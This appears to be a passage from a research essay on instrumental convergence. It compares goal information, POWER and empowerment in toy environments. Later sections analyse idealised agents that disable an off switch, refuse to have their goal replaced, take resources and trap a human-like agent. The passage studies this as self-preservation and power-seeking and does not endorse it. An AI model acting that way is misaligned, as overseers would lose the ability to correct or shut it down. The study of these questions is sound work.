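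*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models people as choosing subgoals that make individual actions easier to plan, and reports that this model predicted people's choices well in a large behavioural experiment. The paper contrasts its model with accounts in which people compress behaviour that is already optimal. Van Dijk's measure is closer to those accounts, because it starts from an optimal policy for every goal. Evidence that planning takes effort therefore doesn't directly support a penalty on using goal information once the agent has a plan.

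*A space of goals* concerns a different cost, the information an agent processes to make decisions on the way to a single goal. An interim goal can never shorten the journey, but it can lower the total cost when information counts as well as distance, and the agent may then prefer a longer but simpler route. For example, an agent in an open grid could head for the north wall and then go east along it, without needing to know exactly where it was during either part. It would have to remember which part it was on, so the interim goal helps only if remembering this takes less information than the simpler route saves.

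This evidence makes it likely that limited agents benefit from subgoals. But these studies penalize agents for planning, inference or knowing where they are, whereas the argument requires a penalty for using the goal.

Artificial agents may not need extra computation to use more information about their goal. A neural network of fixed size that takes its goal as an input usually performs the same number of calculations at every step, whether or not the goal changes its choice. *InfoBot* therefore had to include a penalty for using goal information in the training objective. Similar behaviour across goals might still be easier for a network to learn, as it was for Cameron Turner and colleagues' agents when their capacity was limited, but that would reflect a limit on what the network could learn or represent, not a penalty each time it used the goal.

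### Aiming at a state or passing through it

An optimal agent with goal E3 passes through H, but this doesn't show that it is trying to get to H. Nothing in van Dijk's table of action probabilities represents a subgoal. Even for final goals, van Dijk and colleagues say that behaviour can appear goal-directed without the agent explicitly representing a goal. Their definition of a subgoal also doesn't require the agent to be trying to reach it.

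A change in the environment could distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose a direct path opens from S to E3. An agent that cares only about reaching E3 quickly will take the new path once it learns of it. An agent following an option that ends at H will continue to H, even though the direct path is now better. This second agent does aim at H, but only because its designers made H a target. Giving agents options that end at transition states therefore makes the premise true for those agents, but doesn't show that other agents would choose the same targets.

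Donnarumma and colleagues' model of the Tower of Hanoi also has subgoals built in. The planner samples possible subgoals and uses them as waypoints until it has a complete solution. When it chose subgoals by how close they looked to the final position, it had trouble with "counterintuitive" moves, as people do. This is some evidence that people plan through subgoals, but someone who judged each move by how close it seemed to bring them to the final position might make the same mistakes without using subgoals.

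With language models, researchers have to infer aims from text. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* uses InstrumentalEval, a benchmark with six groups of tasks based on the classic convergent drives. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting it as convergent. The paper notes that a convergent response doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal or would behave the same way in another context. Finding that out requires looking inside the model.

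Some definitions of a convergent subgoal don't require an agent to pursue it. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent* uses "subgoal" strictly to mean part of a strategy that an agent is following, and more loosely to mean anything that helps to achieve the goal, whether or not any agent pursues it for that reason. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the usefulness of power from its pursuit, much as Thorstad separates Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit. The strength of either claim depends on what goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

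Thorstad quotes three recent definitions of instrumental convergence. Two require a subgoal to be useful for a wide range or variety of final goals, and the third requires it to be useful for "almost any final goal". The key in the gate example helps with eight of nine goals, so it would satisfy the first two definitions and perhaps the third, even if no agent had ever aimed to get it.

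## Comparison with power and empowerment

The key in the gate example produces no peak in new goal information, even though every agent that reaches the key would lose all its reward by leaving it behind. Two other measures, POWER and empowerment, depend on what an agent could do from a state. POWER averages how well the agent could do from that state across many reward functions, and empowerment measures how much its actions could affect what happens next.

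### POWER and optimality probability

An optimal agent's value at a state, V\*(s), is the most reward it can expect from there. Turner and colleagues average this over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution, after two adjustments:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

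POWER is easy to calculate when the agent can go straight to any of n end states and stay there. Suppose each end state has an independent reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the best one, so its POWER is the average value of the highest of the n rewards. On average, n random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest is at n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two, and 8/9 with eight.

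POWER depends on the size of the rewards. An action's optimality probability is the chance that it is optimal for a random reward function, so it depends only on which action is best. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Because this definition compares the available actions with each other, an agent can seek POWER even if all its actions leave it with less than it had before.

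### What the theorems prove

One theorem applies at any discount factor. Suppose an agent at a fork can take action a or action b, and everything it could do after b has a counterpart after a, with different states but the same timing. Then, for most ways of distributing rewards, a leads to at least as much POWER as b and is optimal at least as often. "Most" counts rearrangements of the rewards among the states, and critics dispute this way of counting. The POWER result also requires that the agent can't return to the fork after b, and the optimality result requires that no third action leads to the same states.

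The gate example doesn't meet the timing condition, because the side path reaches Z in one step and the route through the gate takes two. If only the end states have rewards, and these are uniformly distributed, the gate is optimal with probability 8γ/9. That is close to 8/9 when γ is near 1, but below one half for short-sighted agents with γ less than 0.5625. Adding a stop on the way to Z would give the side path the same timing as a route through the gate, and the theorem would then apply at every discount factor.

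The other main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so brief delays don't matter. Turner and colleagues describe where such an agent ends up by the pattern of states it visits in the long run, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, then for most ways of distributing rewards, the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The theorem requires that the two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. The gate example meets this condition, with eight end states behind the gate and one on the side path, so an average-reward agent will tend to go through the gate.

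A corollary is that average-reward agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay, if they have other such states to choose from. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that the robot will tend not to stop at that exact spot, but it may still cross it. The theorems about average reward predict where agents end up, but a convergent subgoal is often something they reach on the way.

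### Empowerment

Empowerment doesn't use rewards or goals. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as a measure of the options that are available and visible to an organism. Goal information comes from the same research group at Hertfordshire, where Polani and Nehaniv worked on it with van Dijk.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't imagined the various ways their lives might go with and without one. Salge and colleagues think such judgements reflect a general preference for being prepared. Their measure of preparedness at a state s is

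empowerment(s) = maximum over p(a) of I(A;S′|s)

where A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. An action whose effect the agent can't sense adds nothing. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so it measures influence that the agent could have, not influence that it exerts. In communication theory, the same quantity is the capacity of a channel, the highest rate at which someone can send messages reliably. Here the agent sends messages to its own future senses by acting on the world.

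If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. If outcomes are uncertain, some actions are harder to tell apart by their effects, and one has to find the maximum numerically with a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In *n-step empowerment*, A is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S′ is what it senses at the end. For example, an agent in a grid that can move in four directions or wait has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. These lead to 61 different cells in an open area, which gives 5.93 bits, but only 21 in a corner, which gives 4.39 bits.

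The calculated empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose that in one house a lamp is on when its switch is up, and in another it is on when the switch is down. If the agent knows which house it is in, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it doesn't know, and both houses are equally likely, it can't predict from its choice whether the lamp will be on, so the same calculation gives zero. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on measures of this kind, notes that an agent has to distinguish between states of its environment before it can use empowerment to choose actions.

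### The measures on the gate example

In the table below, the discount factor is near 1. The first column uses independent uniform rewards on the nine end states, and the second uses the original nine goals, each of which rewards a single end state.

| State | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, nine goals | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment | New goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
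| S | 9/10 | 1 | 1 bit | 3.17 bits | 0.503 bits |
| H | 8/9 | 8/9 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Z | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

POWER is highest at S, where all nine end states are still available. Going through the gate gives up one of them, and taking the side path gives up eight. Going through the gate is therefore more POWER-seeking than taking the side path, even though it leaves the agent with slightly less POWER than it had at S. With either set of rewards, the gate is optimal with probability 8/9. This is also the visit share of H, since H can be reached only through the gate.

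Whether S or H ranks higher depends on how far ahead the agent looks. One-step empowerment is lower at S, where the agent has two actions, than at H, where it has eight. With two steps, an agent at S can reach all nine end states, so empowerment is higher there than at H. The order under POWER similarly depends on γ. With uniform rewards on the end states only, POWER is 0.5 + 0.4γ² at S and 8/9 at H, so it is higher at S only if γ is above about 0.986. At γ = 0.9, the values are 0.824 at S and 0.889 at H.

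New goal information is highest at H for a different reason. If each goal has one best action in a state, the goal information the agent needs there is the entropy of the actions' optimality probabilities, counting only the goals that bring an agent to that state. This entropy is high at H because all eight exits are equally likely to be best. But unlike the optimality probabilities, goal information doesn't identify which action is most likely to be best. At S, it would still be 0.503 bits if eight goals required the side path and one required the gate, instead of the reverse.

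All eight exits at H lead to states with the same POWER, so POWER gives no reason to prefer one over another. The choice of exit depends more on the agent's goal than any other choice does. At S, the two actions differ greatly in POWER, and the agent needs little information about its goal to choose between them.

When each action has only one possible outcome, one-step empowerment is an upper limit on the goal information that an optimal agent needs. The agent can ignore the difference between two actions with the same outcome, so it never needs to distinguish more actions than there are outcomes. At S the limit is 1 bit, about twice what the agent uses.

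### A choice that is the same for every goal

In the variant with a key, an agent at K can take the key and go on to H, or leave it and end up in L, the yard with no way out. With uniform rewards on all the end states, including L, the POWER of H is 8/9 and that of L is 1/2. But L would then sometimes be the best end state, so the best choice at K would depend on the goal. With the original nine goals, none of which rewards L, the POWER of H is 8/9 and that of L is zero, so the gap is wider even though the agent needs no goal information at K.

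One-step empowerment at K is 1 bit, because the two actions have different outcomes. At P, it is zero, because both passages lead to H. Empowerment distinguishes K from P, which goal information can't do. The value at K doesn't show which outcome is better, but comparing the next states does, since one-step empowerment is 3 bits at H and zero in the yard. POWER and empowerment can therefore help find preparations that many goals share but that goal information doesn't identify.

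### Unreliable actions

Goal information can also be high where the agent's choice hardly matters. Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals, to end up on the left or on the right, and two actions, each of which reaches its intended side 51% of the time and the other side 49% of the time. The best action depends entirely on the goal, so an optimal agent needs a full bit of goal information. But its actions barely affect where it ends up, so its empowerment is only about 0.0003 bits (1 minus the entropy of a 51–49 split).

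POWER is also low. With uniform rewards on the two sides, it is 0.5033, compared with 0.5 if the agent had no influence and 0.667 if its actions were reliable. An agent that ignored its goal would reach the right side half the time, so the full bit of information raises the success rate by only one percentage point.

This problem is worst at optimal performance, where the agent will use any amount of information for any improvement, however small. If using information is penalized, the agent takes the size of the improvement into account. At e^β = 20, the setting at which an agent with goal Z in the original example took the side path 60% of the time, this agent would choose the better action only 51.5% of the time and use about 0.0006 bits. So a peak in goal information that disappears when the penalty increases slightly probably marks a choice that has little effect on performance.

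Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general relation between goals and empowerment. They calculate empowerment over the agent's whole path of states and let the agent react to what happens along the way. This version of empowerment is an upper bound on goal revelation, which is the information that the path carries about the goal. The agent's chances of achieving each possible goal set a lower bound on goal revelation. In the gate example, both bounds are 3.17 bits, because the agent can achieve every goal with certainty and each goal has its own path.

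With the unreliable actions, both limits are about 0.0003 bits, and so is goal revelation. This is consistent with the full bit, because goal revelation counts only what an observer could learn from the states, while Van Dijk's measure also counts what the observer could learn from the actions. In the gate example, an observer can infer the actions from the states, so the two measures give the same total. When actions are unreliable, an agent may need to use, and may reveal through its actions, far more information about its goal than an observer could learn from the resulting states.

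### Influence over things that don't matter

An agent can have high empowerment even when it has no influence over anything it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals who depends on a robot. The robot can let the person control either a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals or the moves that achieve the goals. With the switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. With the useful moves, the person can achieve any of the four goals at any of the three steps or do nothing, which gives log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

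A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, although the person could then achieve none of the goals. Goal revelation is zero with the switches and 2 bits with the useful moves. Adding more switches can make the gap in empowerment arbitrarily large. Goal information avoids this problem because an optimal agent that uses as little information as possible ignores differences that don't matter to any goal. POWER avoids it if the rewards don't depend on the switches, but not if every arrangement of the switches has its own random reward.

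Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state the agent had eight actions with uncertain effects and five possible outcomes, all of which were possible goals. The same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, far more than the 2% expected by chance. These environments contained nothing like the switchboard, so the agreement could be much lower elsewhere.

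In a third of the states, at least two of the five goals shared the same best action. Some convergence on actions can therefore arise without doorways, keys or any other designed structure, although two goals out of five is not a majority.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues give two kinds of case in which they think POWER matches intuition and empowerment doesn't. The first concerns the choice of horizon. In one of their environments, n-step empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as n increases. For example, an agent might have to alternate between a hallway and either of two rooms. From the hallway, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps but must be in the hallway after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1 bit and zero. POWER uses a discount factor to combine rewards from different times, and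 it approaches a limit as that factor approaches 1.

The second kind of case concerns control over the states an agent passes through on the way. Turner and colleagues compare two environments in which an agent passes through one of several black states and later reaches a red one. The agent can choose the black state and the red state independently in only one of the environments. Empowerment is the same in both for every number of steps, because it depends only on how many states the agent could be in at the end.

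A version with two black states and two red ones shows the difference. In one environment, each black state leads only to its own red state, while in the other, the agent can go from either black state to either red state. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER at the start is 0.617 in the first environment and 0.667 in the second. Goal information can also distinguish them, because the agent makes one choice in the first environment and can use at most 1 bit about its goal, but makes two choices in the second and can use 2 bits.

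Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring how much actions affect the whole path, instead of only its last state, could fix empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version does this, but it would still give the switchboard more empowerment (2 bits) than the useful moves (1 bit).

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, writes that POWER "seems better" than empowerment for quantifying an agent's power. That is reasonable if power means the ability to achieve goals, which POWER measures directly. But POWER requires someone to specify how likely each reward function is, whereas an agent can calculate its empowerment knowing only what its actions do. Salge and colleagues consider this independence from any task one of the main attractions of empowerment.

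Salge and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a desired state with low empowerment. In the gate example, such an agent would go to H and, if it could wait there, would never leave, because every exit leads to a state with no empowerment. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that empowerment and goal information both favour keeping options open, but that goal information does so in an agent that has a goal. Their agent puts off choosing an exit until it reaches H, then chooses one.

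### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents do not always tend to seek POWER, even though POWER measures how well they can do. In their counterexample, an agent can go north or north-east. With uniform rewards and a discount factor approaching 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. After going north, the agent could settle anywhere it could settle after going north-east, plus one more place. Yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3.

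The depot variant of the gate example is more extreme. The depot has a direct exit to each of the nine end states, so its POWER with uniform rewards is 9/10, compared with 8/9 at H. If γ is above about 0.996, even the first step along the track to the depot leads to a state with more POWER than H. Yet taking the track is never optimal, because the direct routes are shorter.

A detour of this kind is possible because different actions lead to the same end states. Turner and colleagues prove that when two actions instead lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal for average reward. They think such choices are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

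The measures can also disagree because POWER averages value across goals, while optimality probability counts the goals for which an action is optimal. Suppose reaching the right end state is worth 1 for each of the eight goals behind the gate, but 100 for goal Z. The gate is still optimal for eight of the nine goals, but the average value available is 8/9 at H and 100/9, or about 11, at Z. The side path now leads to far more POWER, even though most goals require the gate. New goal information at S stays at 0.503 bits because only the size of the rewards has changed.

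Optimality probability comes closer than POWER to measuring whether a state is a convergent subgoal, meaning one that helps with most goals. POWER is more useful for judging how well placed an agent would be in a state, whether or not it had a reason to go there. A state with high POWER may be a convergent subgoal, but that also depends on how far out of the way it is.

### What goal information adds

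Van Dijk's grids of rooms are reversible, since an agent can always move back to the cell it just left. Turner and colleagues prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states that can reach each other in one step differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by at most 0.01. As γ approaches 1, POWER becomes the same everywhere in the grid, so it no longer distinguishes doorways from the cells around them.

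Empowerment similarly becomes the same in every cell if the agent can wait as well as move and has enough steps to cross the whole grid, because the agent can then reach every cell from anywhere. In the large grid, which has about 675 cells, empowerment would be 9.4 bits throughout. With a shorter horizon, empowerment varies between cells, but the cells that stand out depend on the number of steps.

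The peaks in goal information don't disappear in this way. When each goal is a single cell and moves are deterministic, the shortest paths are optimal at any discount factor between 0 and 1, so the agent has to choose between doorways at the same places whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. Goal information can therefore pick out structure on the way to a goal that measures of long-run opportunity miss. This is most useful when the agent can undo its moves, and less so when a wrong move permanently closes off an end state.

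Neither POWER nor empowerment depends on what an agent has already decided. When the woman walking to the station reaches the square, her one-step empowerment is 1 bit, because she can take either path, but her new goal information is zero. Someone who wanted to know what she had to keep in mind, or when to ask her about her plans, would learn more from changes in goal information than from her options at each point.

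### Power with limited information

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which can give odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They illustrate this with an agent that has an enormous number of actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. A second state has three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 3/4. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions would do better in the first state, because it knows how to reach only one end state from the second.

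To deal with such cases, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that replaces the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually use. As the agent learns more about the environment, its policies improve and its POWER under this definition increases. They apply the definition to agents that don't know how the environment works, but it can also cover an agent that knows the environment and limits how much information about its goal it uses.

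In the gate example with the original nine goals, suppose the agent always picks the right exit at H, but the information it uses at S is limited. With γ near 1, its POWER at S is then the average success rate from van Dijk's trade-off. As the limit tightens, this falls from 1 to 0.889, the same as at H. An optimal agent gives up an option by going through the gate, but an agent with a tight enough limit does not, because it would never have used its goal to choose the side path.

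## Survival, resources and keeping one's goal

Omohundro and Bostrom were thinking of survival, acquiring resources, preserving one's goals and improving one's reasoning. Survival and resource acquisition can be modelled in small environments like the gate example, but preserving goals and improving reasoning require changes to the model itself.

### Survival

Suppose the agent passes an off switch on its way to S. It can disable the switch, or leave it alone and stop working for good a moment later. None of the nine goals rewards being off, so the agent disables the switch whichever goal it has. The choice requires zero bits of goal information, as does taking the key.

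The original argument for instrumental convergence considers one goal at a time. Stuart Russell, in a passage that Taylor (2016) quotes, expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". An agent with goal E3 disables the switch because it can't reach E3 otherwise, regardless of what agents with other goals would do. Goal information depends on all nine agents, and it is zero here because they all take the same action.

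The measure would also be zero if all the agents left the switch alone. Designers could cause this by adding a large enough reward for being off to all nine reward functions. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish agents that all resist shutdown from agents that all accept it.

Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about survival, but allow for goals that reward being off. An agent that enters a terminal state can never leave it. Average-reward agents tend not to end up in any particular state if they have alternatives, so they tend to avoid a terminal state that represents shutdown.

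Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the rules of the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its score. In their example, moving left kills the player immediately. The game-over screen shows the final position, so there are many different game-over states, and some reward functions favour the one reached by moving left. But the player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by staying alive, so most reward functions favour another direction.

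We can compare this with goal information by giving the off state its own random reward, drawn in the same way as those of the nine end states. With γ near 1, being off is then the best outcome one time in ten and disabling the switch is optimal otherwise, so the choice takes 0.469 bits of goal information. Adding end states makes disabling the switch optimal for a larger share of agents, and with 1,000 end states the choice takes only 0.011 bits.

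A limit on goal information can increase this agreement, as it did at S. If nine in ten goals favour disabling the switch and β is below ln 9 (about 2.2), even an agent that would prefer to be off disables the switch.

Both results change if shutdown is temporary. If someone always restarts the agent with the same goal, it loses only time. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing, so it has no reason to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, a pause of five steps reduces the value of a goal behind the gate from 9 to 5.3, so the agent still has a reason to disable the switch.

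### A model of resource acquisition

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a formal model of Omohundro's claim about resources. It has four main assumptions:

- The universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state.
- At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones.
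- The agent's utility is a sum with one term for the final state of each region.
- The agent always finds a sequence of actions with the highest possible utility.

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether the agent would still take resources from such a region.

*Subgoals shared across many goals* defines a *cheap lunch* as a series of actions in one region that produces something new and never leaves the agent with less than it put in. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. The paper gives solar panels as an example of actions that eventually return the resources they use. The formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to return whatever it used, and building a panel uses energy that the agent recovers only later.

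Let u be the most utility the agent can get from regions other than i without taking resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i, using only resources the agent can spare, would produce enough resources for the agent to get more than u from the other regions. Then, by the main theorem, every optimal strategy takes at least one action in region i that produces resources.

The proof relies on an indifferent agent getting the same constant, c, from region i whatever it does there. If the agent takes nothing from the region, its total is at most u + c. If it takes the cheap lunch and uses the proceeds elsewhere, its total is higher, so taking nothing can't be optimal. The result also holds for an agent that cares about region i, provided it gains more elsewhere than the difference between the best and worst states of region i.

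The theorem guarantees only one productive action, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give an example in which the agent takes nearly everything. In their Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to get a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. When there is one region it doesn't care about, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits, provided the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits. If it does care about that region, it still changes the 0s there to 1s or burns them for energy.

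### How far the theorem goes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to acquire resources. However, their theorem only gives a condition under which resources help with a given utility function. It includes no distribution over goals, so it doesn't show how many goals meet the condition. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* includes it among the theorems meant to make the argument for power-seeking precise.

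The model also leaves out some reasons an agent might have not to collect resources. The agent can act in every region at once and take any number of steps without losing utility, so collecting resources is never a detour, unlike going to the depot in the variant of the gate example.

This matters for an objection that Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thinks resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that a machine with plenty of energy elsewhere would still take Earth's resources unless taking them required more than it yielded. They think this is unlikely, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their reply is convincing for a machine that can build more machines and work in many places at once, but a machine that had to choose one place might well go elsewhere.

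Others have argued that trade and cooperation are convergent too, and that intelligent machines would therefore behave ethically. In the model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking resources by force. Cooperation therefore depends on how powerful the agent is compared with its trading partners.

### Gathering and spending

A small example shows how much goal information an agent needs to use a general-purpose resource. An agent starts at a mine, where it can dig up a coin or leave for a shop. Once it leaves, it can't return. The shop sells eight items for three coins each, and the agent is equally likely to want any one of them. It prefers to get its item sooner.

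Every agent digs up three coins, walks to the shop and buys its item. The first four choices require no information about the agent's goal, and the purchase requires 3 bits. Holding three coins is a convergent subgoal, but the agent's use of new goal information peaks later, when it spends them.

This pattern depends on the prices. Suppose instead that the items cost from one to eight coins, with one item at each price. Every agent digs up the first coin, but after that it needs information about its goal to know when to stop. These decisions take an average of 3 bits in total across goals. When the agent reaches the shop, the number of coins it has already reveals which item it wants, so the purchase takes no new goal information. Gathering a resource therefore needs little goal information when different goals require similar amounts of it, but can need a lot when the amounts differ.

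The table compares different numbers of coins in this second version. An agent can buy any item that it can afford, but only one.

| Coins | Goals whose agents collect at least this many | Goals attainable at the shop | Empowerment at the shop | New goal information at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 of 8 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 4 | 63% | 4 of 8 | 2 bits | 0 |
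| 5 | 50% | 5 of 8 | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| 8 | 13% | 8 of 8 | 3 bits | 0 |

More than half of the goals require at least four coins, but only half require five. Acquiring coins is therefore a convergent subgoal only up to four coins. An agent with eight coins is better placed than one with four because it can attain any of the goals, but most agents have no reason to dig that long.

New goal information doesn't reflect this improvement because it compares what agents with different goals do in the same state, and the value of another coin is a difference between two states. POWER and empowerment rise with the number of coins because they depend on what the agent could buy, including items that no optimal agent with that many coins would want.

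The same problem affects savings. Suppose all the items have the same price, which is equally likely to be three or five coins, and the agent learns which only at the shop. With a discount factor of 0.9, digging up two extra coins reduces the value of the item by 19% but doubles the chance of being able to buy it, so every agent collects five coins. The extra coins are worth collecting for all eight goals, yet the decision to collect them takes zero bits of information about the goal.

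Coins are easy to rank, because an agent with more coins can buy everything that an agent with fewer can. Many other resources are harder to compare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent resources as sets, so an agent clearly has more only if it keeps everything it had and adds something. Their theorem doesn't cover trades, such as swapping a map for a boat. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power is partly true but may be of limited use for prediction, partly because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

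### Keeping one's goal

The argument for goal preservation is that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine expects to make fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

In van Dijk and colleagues' model, the goal stays fixed until the agent achieves or abandons it. A least-commitment policy prepares the agent for a change of goal, but the model gives the agent no way to cause or prevent one.

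One workaround is to treat the agent with the new goal as part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a similar device for death, in which the agent permanently loses every action that has any effect. They call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". In the gate example, a technician before S could offer to replace the agent's goal with one drawn at random from the nine. If the agent refuses, it achieves its original goal. If it accepts, a successor pursues the new goal, and the original goal has only a one in nine chance of being achieved. An agent with any of the nine goals would refuse, so the choice takes zero bits, just as disabling the off switch did.

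The result changes if we judge the outcome by whichever goal the agent has at the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching Z is worth 10 and reaching any other end state is worth 9, because Z is closer. A randomly chosen goal is therefore worth 9.11 on average. An agent with goal E3 would gain by accepting the offer, even though it would probably never reach E3. It would gain even more if it could choose Z as its new goal. An agent that judges its future this way has a reason to replace its goal with an easier one.

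A proper extension would need a goal G_t that can change at each step, with probabilities that depend on the agent's actions. It would also need a rule for choosing which of the agent's goals determines the value of an outcome, because without one the question of whether agents preserve their goals has no answer.

The measure of new information would also have to change. Suppose the woman walking to the station forgets her preference when she reaches the square and chooses again at random between the river and the market. Her first choice would then give no information about her second, so the square would require 1 bit of new goal information instead of zero. The whole walk would require 3 bits, more than the 2 bits of entropy in the goal she set out with, so the goal's initial entropy would no longer limit the total.

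### Improving one's own reasoning

An agent that already finds the best strategy has no reason to become better at reasoning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise this limitation of their model and suggest that modelling less capable agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power or becoming more rational. Van Dijk's agents have something to improve because they are limited in one way, by how much information about their goals they use.

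In van Dijk's objective, 1/β is the price of a nat of goal information, measured in units of utility. We can therefore represent better reasoning as a lower price, or a higher β. At the hub, where the agent has to choose one of eight exits, the policy formula gives a success rate of

e^β / (e^β + 7)

if the right exit has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. This is 53% when e^β is 8, 74% when it is 20 and 93% when it is 100. The improvement is the same for all eight goals behind the gate.

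At S, a lower penalty on information (a higher e^β) mainly helps an agent with goal Z, which never takes the side path when e^β is 8 but usually does when it is 100. Agents with the other goals make slightly more mistakes at S but gain far more at the hub. If an agent could raise e^β from 8 to 100 before reaching S, without losing much time, it would benefit from doing so under any of the nine goals. Deciding to do so would therefore take zero bits of information about its goal.

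However, van Dijk sets β himself, and the agent cannot change it. The look-ahead measure of van Dijk and Polani, which also counts the information an agent will need later, comes closer to self-improvement. In his thesis, van Dijk reports that minimising this measure can lead agents to simplify their environment and develop a memory that helps them predict. These changes reduce the number of bits an agent needs, whereas a higher β reduces the penalty on each bit.

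Economising on information can favour less ability as well as more. Van Dijk describes two evolutionary pressures, one to make better use of spare mental capacity and one to lose capacity that isn't needed. An agent that only has to reach a set level of performance may do best by shedding any capacity it doesn't need to reach that level. Cognitive enhancement is a convergent subgoal only if, for most goals, the benefits of better reasoning would outweigh the resources needed to acquire and maintain it.

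### Competition between agents

The goal-information results all concern a single agent, but two agents can compete for something useful even if their final goals are unrelated. Suppose two agents draw their goals independently from the nine in the gate example, and there is only one key to the gate. They want the same end state 11% of the time, but both need the key 79% of the time (8/9 × 8/9). Neither agent needs goal information to take the key, and they conflict because they would both take the same action at K.

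In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) extend POWER to two agents to study this kind of competition. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI system. H first learns the best policy for each of its possible reward functions without A's influence. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policies and train A to respond to them, because they assume an AI system would learn much faster than a human. For each combination of the agents' positions, they calculate the average value each agent can expect.

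Harris and Suo tested the two agents in a maze of 31 cells, which has 961 combinations of positions if both agents can occupy the same cell. The agents' rewards were statistically independent. They calculated the correlation between the agents' POWER across all these combinations. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Agents' discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
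|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases. H had the least POWER when A was at a junction, where A had more options. When the agents couldn't share a cell, being next to each other restricted both. Short-sighted agents therefore had a common interest in staying apart, which made the correlation less negative. Far-sighted agents had more to compete over, because A could trap H in a dead-end corridor. A had its highest POWER in the positions that allowed this. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9, but didn't publish the data.

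The agents' interests conflicted even when they could pass through each other, because each reward depended on the positions of both agents. For example, H might have been rewarded for being in one corner while A was in another, so A could reduce H's reward by moving elsewhere, even without blocking H's path. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other's reward, and the correlation would have been zero. The first column of the table therefore shows conflict between agents whose goals are independent but concern the same things.

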